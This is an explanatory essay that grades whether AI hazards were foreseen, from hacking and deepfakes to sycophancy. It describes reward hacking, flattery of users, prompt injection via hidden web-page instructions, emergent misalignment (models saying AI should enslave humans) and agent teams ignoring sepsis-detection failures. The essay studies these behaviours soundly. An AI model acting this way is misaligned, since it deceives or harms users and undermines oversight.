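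For AI, one such measure is staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a small group before everyone else. Suppose a model has ten million users and an unknown fault that injures one in 50,000 of them in the first week. A full release would injure about 200 people, while a release to 1% of users would injure about two. There would still be a 14% chance of no injuries in the small group, so a short trial can miss the fault. The company also has to recognise the harm when it occurs, which is harder if users like the behaviour that causes it. OpenAI first tried its sycophantic update on a small share of users, and they liked it.

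Developers can limit the damage from a fault that testing missed if they can withdraw the model. They have to keep the previous version ready to run and decide in advance who can order the switch, because arguing over who is responsible could take longer than the technical work. Withdrawal is much harder once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, since anyone can keep a copy.

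Limits on what a system can do help even if nobody notices the fault. A pharmacy could block any order above the maximum dose for a child's weight, whether a person or a program placed it. The block would stop the order whether it resulted from a unit error, a malicious instruction hidden in an email or a cause nobody has thought of, but someone must first have recognised overdoses as a harm.

None of these measures works well against slow changes. If pharmacies close their phone lines because parents have stopped ringing, withdrawing the chatbot will leave those parents with nobody to ask.

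## Which AI hazards were foreseen and which came as a surprise

One way to judge how well people identify AI hazards is to compare old predictions with what happened later. Hindsight can distort this comparison, because anyone who knows that chatbots flatter their users can find an old remark that seems to predict it. We therefore have to decide what counts as a prediction before we look at the cases.

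### A test for foresight

A hazard counts as foreseen if a text dated before the hazard appeared described both the harm and how it would come about. If the hazard already existed in a minor form, the text must have predicted that it would grow. Courts instead ask what a careful developer should have anticipated, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

Warnings also differ in quality:

- A general warning names only the harm or only the mechanism, or is so loose that many different events would fit it.
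- A specific warning names both closely enough for someone to design a test.
- A specific warning counts as acted upon if a developer or government changed a product, test or rule because of it before the harm became common.

For example, a developer given a specific warning that chatbots confuse milligrams with millilitres could act on it by adding dosing questions to its tests before release.

| Hazard | Earliest relevant text | When it appeared | Grade of warning |
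|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking | 2018, on automated attacks | Marked rise from September 2026 | Specific, partly acted upon |
| Reward hacking | 2016, on how systems game their objectives | Before 2016 in simple systems, later in language models | Specific, partly acted upon |
| Sycophancy | 2016, on user approval as a training signal | Widely noticed in April 2025 | General in 2016, specific by 2022, not acted upon in time |
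| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 1976, on users of an early chatbot | On a large scale in the 2020s | General |
| Sexual deepfakes | No clear warning known | Late 2017 | None |
| Prompt injection | 2018, on weaknesses peculiar to AI | September 2022 | General |
| Emergent misalignment | No clear warning known | February 2025 | None |
| Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents | 1968, on groups of people | 2026 | General |
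| Flood of deepfakes in the 2024 elections | Many warnings in 2023 and 2024 | Did not arrive | False alarm |

### Hacking: a good forecast without a date

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted that with AI, a shortage of skilled labour would no longer limit cyberattacks, although they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In one of their scenarios, criminals in eastern Europe use AI tools to find software flaws, lock the devices of tens of millions of people, and demand €300 from each person.

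In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

| Expected in 2018 | Reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attacks become cheaper and more numerous | Attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently |
| Criminals copy methods that researchers developed for defence | Attackers use software originally designed for red teaming |
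| Poorly maintained systems remain exposed | Good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks |
| AI helps attackers avoid detection | The tools are "noisy" and easy to detect, at least for now |
| AI makes new kinds of attack possible | The attackers exploit no new weaknesses |

The first three rows are enough to count as a specific warning. The last two are misses so far, though one agency's account of a few months is too little evidence to settle them. The timing is harder to grade because Brundage and colleagues did not say when attacks would become common. They considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, which takes their forecast to early 2023. Criminals also used AI before September 2026, so the rise does not mark the first attack.

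More recent warnings were more accurate about timing. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform hacking within months. The NCSC's own warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents came later, on 3 November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Officials said then that they had not yet seen attackers' exploitation of known flaws rise as fast as the number of those flaws. Three weeks later the agency dated the rise in incidents to September, so its November warning described a rise that had already begun.

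The response to the 2018 warning was mixed. AI companies now test their models for hacking ability and use red teams, as the report recommended, although they might have done so without it. Many organisations still neglect basic security.

### Reward hacking and flattery

AI systems often learn by trying to maximise a score, called a reward. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. They listed six ways the problem can arise and expected it to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

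The researchers who warned about reward hacking in 2016 had real cases to work from. An evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer, and game-playing systems already exploited bugs to win. Their contribution was to argue, correctly, that these oddities had common causes and would spread. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) still lists reward hacking among the weaknesses of current agents, even though researchers have worked on remedies since 2016.

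"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contains an early hint of sycophancy. Amodei and colleagues noted that designers cannot thoroughly check every result, so they may train a cleaning robot on a signal that is easier to measure, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. A robot trained this way might hide the mess under a rug. Similarly, a chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter them.

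The 2016 text concerns robots and does not mention flattery, so it counts only as a general warning, even though the connection is easy to draw now. A specific warning came in December 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat back a user's stated views. That warning did not help in this case because OpenAI still had no test for sycophancy when it released the sycophantic update of April 2025.

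### What Weizenbaum saw

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

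This reaction surprised Weizenbaum, but his book recorded the harm long before it became much larger. The mechanism he described, people attributing understanding to a program, fits many of the recent cases in which chatbot users lost touch with reality, so the book comes close to a specific warning about delusion. It gives only a general warning about emotional dependence, which the mechanism fits less well. Dependence builds up over months, whereas Weizenbaum described short encounters, and he was writing long before companies trained chatbots on their users' approval.

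### The wrong deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. Brundage and colleagues predicted fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. While they were writing, in late 2017, people began using face-swapping software to put women's faces into pornographic videos. They added a paragraph about this to their report, but it treats the videos mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting what they see and does not discuss the harm to the women.

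Sexual abuse soon proved to be the main use of deepfakes. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it had located online were non-consensual pornography. This use would not have been hard to predict, because people had circulated faked nude photographs of celebrities for years. The workshop behind the 2018 report brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, but somebody who worked with victims of online abuse might well have raised the danger. A less prominent text may contain an earlier warning, since not finding one is weak evidence that none was written.

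Political deepfakes were a false alarm, at least in scale. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and many commentators expected AI fakes to flood that year's elections. Some did appear, including calls shortly before New Hampshire's primary that imitated President Biden's voice and told voters not to vote. But Meta reported in December that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

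The evidence is good enough to conclude that the predicted flood of election fakes did not happen, although Meta's figure covers only what fact-checkers rated on its own platforms. It does not show that the warnings were useless. Twenty technology companies agreed in February 2024 to act against deceptive election content, and if that stopped some fakes from spreading, the warnings may look like false alarms partly because they worked. GPT-2, an early language model, is similarly hard to judge. OpenAI withheld the largest version in 2019 because it feared mass-produced fake news, then released it nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because the danger was exaggerated or because the delay helped.

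### Prompt injection

Brundage and colleagues came closest to an early warning of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in what it reads. They said that AI systems had weaknesses unlike those of ordinary software and that attackers would exploit them. Their examples were corrupted training data and altered images, such as an image of a stop sign with a few pixels changed so that a self-driving car misreads it. Neither example would have led a tester to try hiding a command in an email.

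Researchers publicly demonstrated prompt injection in September 2022, after developers had begun building products on language models. By this section's test, the weakness came with only a general warning, and it surprised developers. They could still have foreseen many of its consequences, including harm to ordinary users. In February 2023, before most people had an assistant that could read their email or spend their money, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in a web page could take over an assistant that read the page.

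### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that few people seem to have expected. They fine-tuned finished language models, or trained them a little further, on computer code with security holes. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

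Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing, so there is an unusual record of what experts thought beforehand. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about later experiments on the effect, the survey showed that it was "highly unexpected". Experts had long warned that bad training data could produce a bad model, but they had not predicted that a narrow fault would spread so widely.

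Later work has made it less clear what was surprising. In the comments on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a reader points out that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the questions the researchers featured most, but only 5.7% of the time on questions they had chosen in advance. A "jailbroken" GPT-4o, with weakened safeguards, gave misaligned answers 5.2% of the time on the questions chosen in advance.

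*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that harmless training data can have a similar effect. Of the 918 coherent answers from a model trained on aesthetic preferences, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. Another team had found a rate of 4% after training on deliberately harmful code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

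One reading of these results is that almost any narrow training slightly disturbs a model's behaviour, and that insecure code is not unusual in this respect. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours change, so similar rates do not prove that the effects are the same. The hazard still counts as unforeseen, because the survey recorded the experts' surprise at the time. But if the first reading is right, the effect they failed to predict was smaller than the headlines suggested.

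### Did research on people predict how agent teams fail?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

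With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. With another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they were less likely to notice that it would miss sick patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to leave the problem to somebody else. Across the models, a single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

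Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard another person apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. In her 1996 study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, Diane Vaughan described how an organisation full of conscientious engineers can accept a dangerous fault.

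This research identifies the mechanism in people. A specific warning about AI would also have to predict that agents behave the same way, which isn't obvious, because agents don't fear embarrassment or tire of checking. The human studies show the direction of the effect but not its size, and no one could have predicted from them that Mythos Preview would show the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest, three points, on a second task, a news recommender.

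They were more useful for finding a remedy. Naming one person who must act is a familiar answer to diffusion of responsibility, and the most reliable fix for the agents was to name a safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. A 2025 theoretical paper by Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao had also recommended giving one agent authority over the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the paper did not predict their findings, because it analyses who is to blame when several agents could each have prevented a result, whereas they measured whether agents stop acting when they join a team. The distinction is fair, but a developer who had followed the paper's advice would have been better protected.

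Other findings about people also seem to apply to AI agents. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that models that did well on a simple visual test when alone began giving wrong answers under the influence of a majority, as people did in experiments seventy years ago. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), groups did worse in all four simulated settings when each user had a separate agent. Naming a leader helped agents share a budget, but for group food orders, making agents read their messages before ordering worked better. Psychology therefore looks like a good source of hypotheses for testers, though judging how good would also require counting the human effects that agents do not show.

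### How hindsight distorts the grades

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. He asked those people how likely that ending would have seemed if they had not known it. They gave it a higher probability than people who had not been told, even when the ending they had been told was false.

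Shared wording makes it harder to tell whether a hazard was foreseen. In 2023, Critch and Russell used the phrase "diffusion of responsibility" for a category about who is accountable for creating a technology. The agent-team result is about whether members of a team act, so someone searching old texts for the phrase would wrongly count theirs as a successful prediction.

Hindsight may also have affected the agent-team study. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' transcripts and label who had tested, noticed or ignored a problem. They told it in advance how many sepsis cases each team's software had missed. They sensibly instructed it not to reason backwards from the result and to support every label with a quotation. But being told that a run ended badly could still make the model more likely to find signs of neglect, which would strengthen the apparent link between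 neglect and bad results. Hiding the outcome from the model would be a better test.

### Why successes alone prove little

The accuracy of a forecaster and the share of hazards that somebody predicted are separate quantities:

hit rate = predictions that came true / all predictions made

coverage = hazards that somebody predicted / all hazards that appeared

A long enough list of hazards will include most of the hazards that occur, but most of its entries will not occur. The MIT repository, for instance, probably includes most of the hazards that have occurred, but that would not make each entry a good forecast.

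Brundage and colleagues are easier to assess because they listed 19 kinds of malicious use, but they attached no probabilities to them, said they were not definitive forecasts, and noted that some were already happening on a small scale. Suppose a grader decided that 12 of the 19 had come true by 2023, a hit rate of 63%. If five of those 12 were already happening in 2018, a stricter grader would remove them from both counts and get 7 out of 14, or 50%. Some items are also hard to grade. In one scenario, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister. No such attack seems to have occurred, but Brundage and colleagues never said it would.

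Coverage is no easier to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the hazards that appeared. The nine cases here are well known, and people tend to remember hazards that were famously predicted or came as a famous shock. The cases are also not independent, since Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both the 2016 paper and the 2018 report.

### What the foreseen hazards had in common

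The best warnings extrapolated from existing examples. Brundage and colleagues knew about automated searches for software flaws, Amodei and colleagues knew about programs that cheated at games, and Weizenbaum had watched people confide in ELIZA. They also had reason to expect such problems to grow, because criminals want cheaper attacks and a system in training will take whatever route earns the most reward. Emergent misalignment had no obvious precedent, and it depends on how a model generalises from its training, which no reliable theory could predict.

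Some hazards came as a surprise even though they had forerunners. Faked nude photographs existed long before deepfakes, but forecasters were focused on other risks. Programmers had spent years defending databases against commands hidden in ordinary text, an attack closely related to prompt injection, but the products that would be vulnerable to prompt injection did not exist yet. Both forerunners are much easier to recognise now than they would have been in 2015, so hindsight may have influenced this explanation.

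These nine cases were chosen for their fame, so they cannot establish a rule. Emergent misalignment is the only one without a clear forerunner, and regrading one or two of the others would change the pattern. The cases do support the more modest advice to take small, odd failures seriously and ask who would benefit if they grew.

Better evidence would take little effort to collect. Betley and colleagues asked experts what they expected before publishing the results, so hindsight could not influence their answers. If researchers did this routinely, including for results that turned out as everyone expected, they would eventually have enough cases to show which kinds of hazard experts can foresee.
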